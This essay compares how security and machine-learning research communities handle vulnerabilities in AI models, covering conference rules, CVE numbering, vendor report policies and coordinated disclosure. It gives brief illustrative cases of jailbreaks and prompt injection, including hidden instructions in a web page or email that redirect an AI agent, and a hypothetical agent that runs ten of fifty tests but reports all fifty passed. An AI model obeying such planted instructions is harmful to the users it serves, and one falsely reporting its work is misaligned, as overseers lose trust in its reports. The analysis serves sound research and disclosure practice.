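# How Security Researchers and Machine Learning Researchers Handle Vulnerabilities in AI Models

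## The two communities and how they publish

Researchers regularly find ways to make artificial intelligence models misbehave, for example by misreading a picture, leaking training data or writing something their developers trained them to refuse. Before publishing, the researchers have to decide whether to warn the developer, how much of the attack to release, and what sort of attacker to assume. Two research communities have developed different habits for making these decisions. The computer security community has spent decades studying break-ins to software, hardware and networks, and its conferences have written rules about the duties of people who find weaknesses. The machine learning (ML) community, which builds and studies models, puts papers online immediately, shares code, and compares methods by their scores on fixed public tests called benchmarks.

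Both communities now publish attacks on the same models, and many researchers publish in both. The communities differ in their norms, and the same researcher may follow either set depending on where they submit a paper.

### What the attacks are

Policy researchers and engineers convened by Georgetown University and Stanford defined a model narrowly in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), as only the set of parameters, the numbers that training produces. In a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, the model is just those numbers. The camera, the software that resizes the picture and the rules that act on the answer belong to the wider AI system.

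An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model err. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) gives the usual example, in which small changes to a few pixels, nearly invisible to a person, make the model mistake a cat for a dog.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections mostly concern language models, which read and write text. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a pupil might get final answers from a homework tutor trained to give only hints by asking it for a short play in which a teacher reads out the answer key. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a soup recipe on the web and get one that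 ends with a limerick, because the cook hid a line in the page telling any AI reader to add it. The pupil is working against the developer, whereas the cook is working against a user who made an ordinary request.

Because some reviewers now use language models, conference organizers have had to write rules about prompt injections in submitted papers. NeurIPS (2026) prohibits authors from planting them, and USENIX reserves the right to reject papers that contain them.

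### The conferences and their size

Computer scientists publish their main results at conferences, where committees review full papers and acceptance counts as much as a journal article does in other fields. The four leading security conferences are the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The three leading machine learning conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

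The ML conferences are far larger. In 2026, ICML received 24,661 submissions, accepted 6,552 and drew 20,456 people to Seoul, up from 2,429 at its 2017 meeting in Sydney. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and accepted 5,355 (27.4%). *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions.

Doupé (2025) reports in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* that USENIX Security 2025 received 2,385 submissions and that the organizers rejected 350 of them for breaking the submission rules. NDSS, another security conference, accepted 265 papers for 2026. ICML alone handles about ten times as many submissions as USENIX Security, and most of them have nothing to do with attacks. ICLR needed 18,054 reviewers in 2026. Probably few of them had ever reported a weakness to a company, while a security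 committee will usually include several people who have.

Security conferences also struggle with the number of submissions. The chairs of USENIX Security 2025 complained that six people were each listed as an author on 20 or more submissions. For 2026, USENIX limited each author to seven papers per reviewing cycle.

### What reviewers reward

NeurIPS reviewers grade each paper from one to four on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and then give an overall score out of six. USENIX judged its 2026 submissions on originality, relevance, correctness and clarity. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 symposium, adds scientific rigor to those criteria. The NeurIPS and USENIX lists are similar, but the same paper would not necessarily do equally well in both places.

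Machine learning papers often fall outside the scope of security conferences, which require relevance to security. USENIX describes its symposium as a systems security venue, and its chairs reject ML papers without review if they do not bear on systems security more broadly. For example, NeurIPS would consider a paper on how badly a model copes with blurry photographs, but USENIX would rule it out of scope because nobody in the paper is blurring the photographs on purpose. The paper would qualify if it added an adversary who blurs them to force a wrong answer and described that adversary in some detail. IEEE S&P similarly requires theorists to argue convincingly that their results matter in practice.

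Security reviewers prize novelty. When Doupé and colleagues asked 21 members of security program committees what they look for, 19 named novelty, nine correctness, seven the evaluation and six the writing. One interviewee, who had chaired a committee, said the field lacks established metrics for evaluating security. ML reviewers have plenty of metrics, and the NeurIPS organizers worry about how heavily reviewers rely on them. In the 2026 handbook, the organizers remind area chairs (the senior reviewers who steer each decision) that new approaches cannot match the best existing results at first. Presumably they include this reminder because reviewers habitually look for a winning score.

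Security conferences may reject a paper even if it reports a real vulnerability. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, the blogger mohannadcse describes reviewing 20 papers for that conference, of which two were accepted. Many of the others reported previously unknown weaknesses but were rejected because they read like technical write-ups. This is one reviewer's experience, though it fits what Doupé's interviewees said about novelty. Security reviewers want a general lesson as well as a vulnerability in a product, so it would be too simple to contrast security bug reports with machine learning science.

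### Preprints, blind review and the calendar

A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before reviewers have approved it. In double-blind review, reviewers do not know who wrote a paper and authors do not know who reviewed it. Preprints make this anonymity harder to keep, because anyone who searches for a preprint's title will find the authors' names.

Under the formal rules, security researchers are as free to post early as ML researchers, and both communities limit publicity during review in roughly the same way. USENIX lets authors post preprints, give talks, and disclose vulnerabilities to vendors or the public during review, as long as they do not time the publicity to tip off reviewers. IEEE S&P also permits preprints and disclosure to vendors, but asks authors not to advertise their results widely. NeurIPS accepts preprints, tells reviewers not to search for them, and may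 treat aggressive advertising as a violation.

The two communities differ in the pressure to post early, which comes partly from how ML conferences decide who was first. NeurIPS treats preprints the same as published papers for this purpose. For the 2026 conference, reviewers could count work against a submission's originality if it was online by March 1, while later work was generally treated as contemporaneous. The organizers say they want authors to have the date stamp of a public preprint. When several groups are testing the same newly released model, a researcher who waits a couple of months to post may find that someone else has posted first.

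The conference calendar also speeds up publication. Each big ML conference has one deadline a year, and the deadlines fall months apart. Abstracts for NeurIPS 2026, held in December, were due on May 4. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives January 22 as that conference's deadline, and ICLR takes papers in the autumn. Researchers whose paper is rejected from one conference can revise it and submit it to the next within months.

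Submission and review take longer at security conferences. USENIX takes papers for its August 2027 symposium in two cycles, with deadlines on August 25, 2026 and January 26, 2027. Authors in the first cycle wait until December for a decision and nearly a year for the symposium, although USENIX puts accepted papers online in between. If a paper is rejected, they cannot resubmit it in the second cycle. IEEE S&P requires authors to wait a year from the original submission before resubmitting a rejected paper there. They can still submit to another security conference, but a rejection delays them more than it would in ML, so they have more reason to finish the work before submitting it.

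Both communities also publish some of the reviewers' opinions. NeurIPS posts the reviews and discussion for every accepted paper, without the reviewers' names. IEEE S&P publishes a short statement with each accepted paper that gives the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. Readers can start with these when judging how far to trust a published attack or defense.

ICLR depends on OpenReview, the website where it runs its reviewing, to keep identities hidden. In the 2026 cycle, somebody exploited a weakness in the site and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed immediately. The organizers reset all scores to what they were before authors replied to their reviews, and assigned every paper a new area chair.

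### How research on attacking models began

In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli dated the first work to 2004 and objected to the many accounts that start with deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Biggio had a stake in the argument because he had published early attacks, but the chronology supports him.

*Visual Spoofing in content based spam detection* (2020) describes the 2004 work, in which Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a continuing contest between a filter's designers and an adversary who alters messages to get past it. They used naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each feature of a message, such as a word, as separate evidence. They worked out the adversary's best changes and then how the filter should respond. A filter designed to account for those changes consistently outperformed an ordinary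 one, sometimes by a large margin.

Dalvi's model assumed that the adversary knew the spam filter perfectly. A real spammer would have to learn about the filter first, so Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek then studied an adversary who reverse-engineers enough of the classifier to attack it. Another group asked whether machine learning can be secure, sorted the possible attacks and defenses into types, and modeled what an adversary could do with full control of a system's training. These are a security researcher's questions, about who the opponent is and what the opponent can access. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues extended this approach by calculating which small changes to an input would shift a classifier's output fastest, and they used those changes to get malicious PDF files past malware detectors.

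At the end of the same year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues posted the paper *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They computed tiny changes that made deep networks misclassify images, and found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others with a different design or different training data. They called these images adversarial examples.

The title suggests their attitude. It bothered them that networks that generalized very well, meaning they could handle data they never saw in training, failed on images that looked identical to ones they got right. The networks were research models, and the finding applied to a whole class of them. It involved no intruder and no product that needed a fix, so it was natural to tell everybody. Much of the ML community's later work on attacks inherited this attitude, which helps explain why warning the developer did not become a habit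 there as it did in security.

The two lines of research were never completely separate. Dalvi's group presented its spam work at a data mining conference, and Biggio's group presented the PDF attacks at a machine learning one. NeurIPS hosted a workshop on learning in adversarial environments in 2007. According to the timeline in *SoK* (2016), a survey of machine learning in security, CCS hosted its first workshop on AI and security in 2008, and ICML hosted one on learning, security and privacy in 2014. Even so, Biggio and Roli found deep-learning researchers "re-discovering well-known phenomena", which suggests that few of them had read the older papers.

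### Where the communities overlap

Zhang's paper has the best available count of where attack and defense papers are published. Zhang took 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, the security community's term for reviews that reorganize a field, and sorted the works they cite into attacks and defenses. That left 1,162 papers. AI conferences and journals published 629 of them, security venues published only 279, and the rest appeared elsewhere or as preprints. Even among the attack papers, AI venues published more than security venues did, 332 compared with 189.

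Security venues did lean more toward attacks, with 2.1 attack papers for every defense paper, compared with 1.12 at AI venues. The ratio was 3.5 at USENIX Security, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defense papers than attack papers. Subject also matters, though, since the computer vision conference CVPR, which Zhang counts as an AI venue, had a ratio of 4.64. The sample includes only papers cited in 16 reviews from security-focused venues, so the ratios suggest a tendency but aren't a full count of what each community publishes.

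The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) exists to serve both groups. Its organizers state in the *Call For Papers* that they want to help build a "unified, coherent scientific community". The fourth meeting took place in Munich in March 2026, and its topics included attacks, defenses, privacy and fairness. The organizers borrow practices from both communities. They invite systematization papers, as security conferences do, and they adapted their 2025 rule on authors' use of language models from NeurIPS. IEEE S&P in turn based its 2027 policy on generative AI on SaTML's 2026 policy.

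Researchers also move easily between the two communities. Nicolas Papernot, who is known for research on attacking and protecting ML models and works at the University of Toronto and Google DeepMind, co-chairs the IEEE S&P 2027 program committee with Michelle Mazurek of the University of Maryland. Researchers who study jailbreaks publish at NDSS alongside those who study compilers and malware.

Academics from the two communities have mixed more with each other than with the people who defend working systems. In a 2023 report, Musser and colleagues recommended that researchers who attack models and cybersecurity practitioners collaborate more closely. Most of the attacks they knew of had taken place in research settings, where a researcher can break a model without dealing with the people who must fix it.

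## What counts as a vulnerability in a model

People who fix ordinary software largely agree on what counts as a vulnerability. Suppose a photo site shows you a stranger's private album when you change one digit in the web address. This violates the security goal of keeping private albums private. The fault lies in an identifiable component, the page that fails to check who is requesting the album. The company that runs the site owns that page and can fix the problem by adding the check.

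The usual definition of a vulnerability depends only on whether a security goal can be broken. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses the definition from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps people who find weaknesses work with the companies responsible for them. It defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviors that allows a violation of a security policy, whether or not anyone wrote the policy down. Most security policies protect confidentiality (only the right people can read something), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) or availability (it works when people need it).

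The routine for handling reports depends on the component, the owner and the fix. A researcher has nobody to warn if there is no owner, and less reason to keep quiet if there is no fix to wait for.

### Checking a model against the four elements

It is often hard to say when a model has violated a security goal. An image classifier gets some pictures wrong even when nobody interferes, so a single wrong answer isn't a violation. Spring and colleagues suggest treating an acceptable error rate as the policy, which an attacker can violate by repeatedly feeding the model inputs that would normally be rare. They concede that security analysts find such statistical policies hard to reason about.

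The goal also depends on where the model is used. Spring and colleagues borrow a CERT/CC colleague's comparison that buildings had no airplane-related vulnerabilities until somebody invented airplanes. Similarly, stickers on stop signs became a problem for machine learning only once cars started reading the signs. In *Position*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) give the example of a vision system that an attacker can trick into confusing red with green, which is far more serious in a self-driving car than at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples.

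The faulty component is even harder to find. A programmer can usually point to the lines of code that let an intruder in, but a model's behavior comes from all its parameters together. According to Bieringer and colleagues, the cause may be bad training data, parameters reused from another model, or the surrounding code, and it may be impossible to prove which.

When one company trains a model and sells access to it, that company is clearly responsible for the model's vulnerabilities. But many developers start from somebody else's model and train it further. For example, developers have turned Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, into medical applications. If one of these gives dangerous advice when attacked, the fault may lie with the medical developer or in the original model.

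Security teams distinguish a fix from a mitigation. A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a mitigation only makes the weakness harder to exploit or limits the damage. Developers mostly mitigate vulnerabilities in models rather than fix them. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that all trained models were vulnerable to an attacker who knew their defenses.

### Flaws, misuse and ordinary errors

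A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary can use to make a system break a security goal. A flaw is any unwanted behavior in a model, with or without an adversary. For example, a model that tutors students has a flaw if it praises every essay, however bad, even if no one has attacked it. If it occasionally makes a mistake in long division, most people would call that an ordinary error and would worry only if it happened more often than the developer had led them to expect.

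Misuse is different again, because the model may be working as intended. A pupil might ask the tutor to correct the grammar in a cruel letter to a classmate. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) points out that nobody expects the makers of spell-checkers to prevent this. But people increasingly expect AI companies to prevent it, which is one reason misuse and vulnerability get confused.

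### Five cases

The four elements hold to very different degrees in five common kinds of report.

| Case | Broken security goal | Faulty component | Owner | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs when someone loads a model file | Yes | Yes, the loading software | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection in an agent with email access | Yes | Disputed: application or model | Often two | In the application, partly |
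| Jailbreak | Disputed | No particular part | Yes | Partial |
| Recovery of memorized training data | Yes, if the data was private | The parameters and the choice of data | Yes | Partial |
| Deception with no attacker | Usually not | No particular part | Yes | Partial |

Loading a model file can run code because some file formats, such as Python's pickle format, can hold instructions as well as numbers. An attacker who hides instructions in such a file can take over the computer of whoever opens it, even though the model's parameters may be fine. This is an ordinary software vulnerability, although it involves a model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* explains that users can remove the risk by converting the file to a safe format or switching frameworks, the software that loads and runs models.

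An agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending messages. Suppose an agent manages somebody's inbox, and a stranger sends an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last ten invoices. If the agent follows the instruction, it breaches confidentiality. The model is arguably at fault for following text that it should only have read, and so is the application for letting it send invoices to strangers without the user's approval. The application's developer can at least add a confirmation step, even if the model still follows hidden instructions.

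Similarly, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a task or bug report) from GitLab, which programmers use to store code and track tasks. The entry in GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists GitLab's product as affected and gives the version numbers, as it would for any other bug.

People disagree about whether jailbreaks violate any security goal. The pupil who tricks the homework tutor into reading out the answer key has broken one of the developer's rules. If the developer's content rules count as a security policy, the CERT/CC definition covers the trick. But the pupil hasn't read anyone's private data or disrupted the tutor for anyone else. The developer owns the model and can train it to resist this request, though probably not every variation on it.

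Language models also memorize parts of their training data. Bieringer and colleagues describe a case in which a particular string caused a model to repeat sensitive training data. Repeating memorized text breaks confidentiality if the text was private, but not if it was a famous poem. The developer can filter the model's output, watch for suspicious queries, or retrain with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record influences the model. The people whose data leaks may never have used the model, so they are unlikely to discover the problem.

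Finally, suppose a programmer asks an agent to run 50 tests on a new program, and the agent runs ten and reports that all 50 passed. Nobody attacked the agent. The false report could do a lot of damage, but it does not usually break a security goal, so this is a flaw and not a vulnerability. The boundary isn't always clear, because the CERT/CC definition does not mention an attacker and so could cover an agent that copied confidential files and hid the fact. Still, there is less reason to keep the details secret when no attacker is involved.

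### A thought experiment with CVE numbers

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning got numbers in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs the program and authorizes other organizations to assign numbers. Security teams depend on these numbers. When US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means having a CVE number. Commercial scanning tools also look for CVE numbers, so a flaw without one is easy to overlook.

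Spring and colleagues ran the thought experiment on two kinds of target, following each through the six stages of handling a vulnerability. The first was gradient descent, an algorithm that trains neural networks by adjusting their parameters step by step to reduce errors. CERT/CC had already published a warning, without a CVE number, that attackers can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers of the attacker's choosing. The second was a pair of downloadable models that detect people in images but miss someone wearing a T-shirt with a particular pattern.

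Discovery would hardly change, except that academics who attack models would count as vulnerability researchers. These academics had published more than 1,900 papers since 2014. Every new model would have open entries in the catalogue when it was released, because no known defense held up against an informed attacker.

Staff who receive vulnerability reports decide which are urgent, often using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 based on a reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues scored the gradient descent warning. An attacker could automate the attack and carry it out over a network, without an account or any help from the user. In the worst case, the attack could make a car's autopilot change lanes and crash. The score was 10.0 even if they assumed no loss of confidentiality. A program that sorts holiday photos would get the same score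 if its developer had trained it by gradient descent. The researchers suspected that the scoring system was at fault.

Analysis means finding the cause and a countermeasure, and researchers had found neither for the algorithm. The T-shirt was easier to deal with because it was a specific threat to specific models. A site could install infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt, or require everyone to wear a uniform.

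Coordination brings together whoever finds a vulnerability and whoever must act on it. But nobody owns gradient descent, and there was no list of the products that used it or either of the two models. Academics would also wonder why a weakness they had discussed for years now needed a vulnerability number. Some might see a number on their own model as a mark against it and stop sharing their models.

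Spring and colleagues expected the ML and security communities to clash over disclosure. They described the ML community's practice as "zero notification" because researchers tended to publish without first warning the people who develop or use the algorithm. In security, the practice is to give the vendor time to prepare a fix before publishing.

The last stage is response, when security teams look for affected systems and repair them. Simple scans probably couldn't reveal which algorithm had trained the model inside a product, so teams would have to search their records by hand. They might then have no patch to install, in which case they could only accept the risk, add general protections or stop using the affected system.

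The CVE rules at the time seemed to call for a number anyway, because they assigned a single number to a specification or function when there was no secure way to use it. Floating-point arithmetic, the approximate way computers handle decimals, has known errors but gets no number because programmers know how to use it safely, whereas nobody knew how to train a model safely with gradient descent. Several CERT/CC staff still felt that the problem was a type of weakness and not a vulnerability in a product, and Spring and colleagues made no recommendation on whether to assign a number.

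One real entry, CVE-2019-8760, comes close to being a CVE number for a model. It concerned Face ID, Apple's face recognition software, and Apple said it fixed the problem by improving Face ID's machine learning models. A face lock has an obvious security goal, and Apple owned the models and could replace them. So a model can have all four elements, at least when its only purpose is security.

### CVE numbers for AI since 2020

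The CVE Program has moved cautiously since then. Its working group on AI dates to August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported that a survey about assigning CVE numbers to AI-related vulnerabilities had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October the working group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and bugs in model loading. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasized that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

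AI companies have joined the program on similar terms. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers for its own products but excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and other unwanted behavior. It also generally doesn't assign numbers to security problems on its own servers, presumably because customers have nothing to update. These exclusions leave out much of what could go wrong with a hosted model. Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that Anthropic gained the power to assign CVE numbers in July 2026, for software, services and open-source projects.

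MITRE also keeps a list of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), where the doubtful CERT/CC staff thought the gradient descent problem belonged. In 2020 the list had one entry about attacks on machine learning. The April 2026 edition of MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* has four, covering adversarial examples, unchecked output from generative models, outside text that a model can wrongly treat as instructions, and insecure settings for running a model. MITRE notes there that attacks are still difficult to separate from the weaknesses behind them, and that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from common software weaknesses.

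The CVE Program has recently focused more on AI that finds bugs than on bugs in AI systems. In July, it held a forum on the large number of software vulnerabilities that people are discovering with the help of models, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered (CVE Program, 2026).

### What AI companies accept

Each company chooses which reports it will take, whatever the CVE Program decides. Piao and colleagues examined 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They searched the vendors' websites and the platforms that run bug bounties, which are programs that pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. When a vendor's policy mentioned AI, they also traced how the wording had changed. They compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and with 260 academic articles.

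They found that 36% of the vendors had no policy or channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among companies that supply models, only 8% lacked a channel, and 48% mentioned AI.

Vendors whose policies discussed AI were most likely to accept reports that resembled traditional break-ins. All nine policies that listed improper access to data accepted it. Nine of ten accepted model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it repeatedly, and ten of 14 accepted prompt injection. Vendors most often excluded jailbreaks, which three of 11 accepted, and hallucinations, which one of seven accepted. These numbers are small, so a few companies changing their policies would shift the percentages a lot.

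When vendors rejected reports, eight wanted more evidence of impact and seven regarded the behavior as expected. Google said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI said that model safety issues "cannot be fixed directly". These objections match the gaps in the table of cases. Google doubts that a jailbreak breaks a security goal, and both companies doubt that there is a fix.

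Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles. The 46 proactive vendors explained how to report AI problems. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encouraged such reports, 29 added AI to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI, sent people to a separate channel with no reward. Another 115 were silent about AI. The remaining 103 were labeled restrictive, which is a little misleading because 96 of them had no channel for reports of any kind and only seven explicitly refused reports about AI.

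A company whose policy doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no mention of them in its policy but had patched one in which prompt injection let an attacker run code.

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents in the database, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them. The database relies heavily on press coverage, which probably inflates the 41% figure, since a chatbot's offensive remark makes a better news story than a quietly repaired leak. Vendors were also slow to catch up with research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Piao and colleagues took their sample of research from security conferences, so it is weak evidence of how well the policies match the interests of the ML community.

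### Do model flaws need their own process?

Bieringer and colleagues think that adapting the existing process to AI is "doomed to fail". A report about ordinary software usually reveals a new bug, but everybody already knows that nearly all models are open to certain kinds of attack, so it is more useful to learn which of these weaknesses attackers are exploiting. Attacks on models can also succeed one input at a time, so there could be far too many incidents for a process that requires engineers, lawyers and press officers to work on each one. Outsiders often can't verify a report without the model or its training data, which companies keep secret.

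One proposal is for organizations to collect harmful inputs and share them in batches. A company that keeps its model secret could demonstrate the cause of an incident on a public model instead. An independent body would oversee the reporting.

The opposing view is that a flaw counts as a vulnerability if it lets an attacker break a security goal, whatever the method. Piao and colleagues explain this position with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone enters database commands into a website form. If private data leaks, the company should pay to fix the leak whether the attacker used SQL or prompt injection. Piao and colleagues suggest that most vendors seem to agree, since 82% had no AI-specific policy, though some of those vendors may not have thought about it.

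NVIDIA goes further and compares attacks on models to SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the fault lies with the application that passed on the attacker's commands. It allows one possible exception, for models in which someone deliberately planted a hidden trigger during training. But the comparison understates the model's part in the problem, because nobody can clean up what a language model reads as dependably as web programmers can clean up what they pass to a database. The application's developer can therefore limit the damage but can't remove the cause.

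The ordinary process is enough for malicious code in a model file. It also works reasonably well for the email agent, as the fix at Cursor suggests. But other applications built on the same model may have the same problem, and the model's developer may never hear about it. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors forward such reports to the developer, which would help without requiring a new system.

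People who want to keep the ordinary process disagree about memorized data. If only the security goal matters, a leak of private records is plainly a vulnerability. NVIDIA argues that it is not, because the model is behaving as expected and the application should protect the data. That doesn't help someone whose medical history has appeared in a stranger's chat, and it seems more sensible to tell the developer who chose the training data than the maker of each application. Bieringer and colleagues propose reproducing the problem on a public model, which would be valuable here because other developers could then test their own models for the same leak.

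Jailbreaks fit the ordinary process for handling vulnerabilities only when they lead to a further breach, such as access to another user's account. A vendor can say without contradiction that other jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities, but people who find them still need somewhere to report them. Sharing them in batches makes sense because a developer can learn more from seeing a thousand examples together than from negotiating over each one separately.

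Neither approach is much use to the programmer whose agent skipped 40 tests. The ordinary process requires a security goal, and Bieringer and colleagues restrict their proposal to incidents caused by attacks. The programmer would need a scheme that accepts reports of flaws in general, whether or not anyone is exploiting them.

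## The duty to warn the developer

A researcher who finds a way to attack a model can tell the developer, publish straight away, or keep quiet. Security conferences expect researchers to tell the developer first and may reject a paper whose authors haven't. The leading ML conferences ask for much less. NeurIPS covers the subject in one sentence of its code of ethics, and ICML has no rule of its own.

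### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

For a long time, software companies preferred to keep weaknesses in their products secret, hoping attackers would not find them. According to Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, the security community has largely rejected this approach, known as security through obscurity, because secrets are hard to keep, secrecy gives people a false sense of security, and science depends on openness. Secrecy also removed much of the pressure to fix weaknesses, since a company could leave one alone for years if customers never heard about it.

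In the 1990s, many researchers turned to full disclosure, publishing all the details without waiting for a fix. They often posted on Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. Companies found it harder to ignore a weakness that their customers had read about, and system administrators could at least switch off the affected software. But attackers could read the list too. Lent and colleagues point out that attackers tend to move faster than defenders, who have other work to do. They cite the security company Rapid7, which reported in 2022 that attackers had used more than half of the widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure.

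Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the company privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes. The company still has a reason to hurry because the researcher will eventually publish. The process has had an international standard, ISO 29147, since the 2010s. Academics often call it "responsible disclosure", but *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez et al., 2025) notes that people in industry prefer "coordinated". Presumably they dislike the implication that anyone who publishes sooner is irresponsible.

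### The steps

On the photo site from the previous section, strangers can open private albums. A researcher who notices this sends the company a report with enough detail to reproduce the problem, perhaps using two test accounts to avoid looking at anyone's real photographs. The company's engineers try it and confirm the problem, or they may reply that they can't reproduce it or don't regard it as a vulnerability.

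Once the engineers have confirmed the vulnerability, they write and test a fix while the researcher keeps the details private. The two sides usually agree on a date for going public. The company then releases the fix with an advisory, a short notice of which versions are affected, how serious the problem is and what users should do about it. Finally, the researcher publishes the full account, often as a conference paper. By then, anyone who has installed the fix is protected from attackers who read it.

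This is manageable with one company. But suppose the faulty code came from a free photo-album package that 200 sites had copied. The researcher may not know all of them, and the first site to announce a fix would alert attackers to the flaw in the other 199. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can track down the companies, share the details in confidence and get everyone to agree on a date for announcing the fix. USENIX advises authors to consider a coordinator when a vulnerability is widespread, and gives the example of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

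Sometimes researchers have nobody to coordinate with. Lent and colleagues retell a dilemma from Tadayoshi Kohno and colleagues, in which researchers find a vulnerability in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Publishing would let patients decide for themselves what to do, while keeping quiet would spare them worry about a problem that nobody can fix. Kohno's group showed that respectable moral theories support either choice. A similar dilemma could arise with an open-weight model that nobody maintains, although most people can replace a model more easily than an implant.

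Coordinated disclosure can work for models. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out how to steal part of a commercial language model. They told OpenAI, and published only after the company responded and reduced the risk. Sometimes, though, the developer has no easy fix. When researchers found illegal images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a huge public dataset for training models, its maintainers took it offline. Companies that had already trained models on it had to choose between retraining them and accepting the risk. Lent and colleagues think the warning was still worthwhile because the companies could at least make an informed choice.

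Lent and colleagues also see a problem of scale. Researchers who study language models are under pressure to test an attack on as many models as possible. A script can run the same attack on 20 models overnight, but somebody still has to write to each developer personally and deal with the replies.

### What the conferences require

For its 2026 symposium, USENIX expected authors to disclose a vulnerability as soon as they discovered it. It reasoned that publishing before the company knows puts users at risk, but so does keeping quiet, because an attacker may find the same weakness independently, and that companies need time to prepare a fix. Authors who wanted to wait had to argue convincingly that the delay was best for users or for people in general. USENIX warned that it might reject papers whose authors had neither disclosed before submission nor justified the delay. It also told authors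 to state whom they had warned and what happened as a result.

Disclosing before submission can also spare reviewers an awkward choice. In another of Kohno and colleagues' dilemmas, a reviewer who works for a software company receives an anonymous paper that describes a severe vulnerability in one of the company's products. Telling the company would protect its customers but break the confidentiality of peer review. Lent and colleagues observe that the reviewer might never face this choice if the authors had planned from the start to warn the company.

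IEEE S&P gives authors a little longer. For its 2027 symposium, it strongly recommends disclosing by submission, and authors who haven't must explain why and describe their plans. They must disclose by the deadline for the rebuttal, their written reply to reviewers' questions. The program chairs can extend this limit only in exceptional situations. Because the conference no longer accepts papers on condition that authors make changes, reviewers may treat a missing disclosure as a reason to reject. Authors who have received a CVE number must leave the full number out of the submission, since it could reveal who they are.

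CCS requires an ethics section in papers that analyze real-world vulnerabilities, and it follows the USENIX 2026 policy for detailed guidance. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), which compares conference rules, reports that NDSS also asks for coordinated disclosure in some circumstances.

The disclosure rules at USENIX and IEEE S&P don't settle what counts as a vulnerability in a model. USENIX lists jailbreaks and prompt injection among the attacks it wants papers about, but its rule doesn't specify whether researchers must report every successful jailbreak to the developer. IEEE S&P applies its rule to any kind of vulnerability in a deployed system, but doesn't specify whether every jailbreak counts as one. An author who thinks jailbreaks aren't vulnerabilities could therefore skip the warning in good conscience, and a reviewer who disagrees could reject the paper.

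Under the NeurIPS code, authors who expose a security vulnerability "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This rule appears in a list of suggested ways to limit harm. The code gives no deadline and does not mention coordinators. Under a separate item, researchers should consider whether applications of their work could open security vulnerabilities and, if so, recommend or build protections. This could include warning the developer, but an author could also comply by writing only a paragraph about possible defenses.

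ICML's *Research Ethics* adapts the NeurIPS code and refers readers to it for a fuller discussion. It asks authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks and encourages them to propose ways to reduce them. Reviewers can flag papers for concerns about "privacy and security", but the example is about personal information in datasets. The document lists prompt injection as a form of research misconduct, alongside plagiarism and fraud.

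| Conference | Rule on warning the developer | Time limit | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
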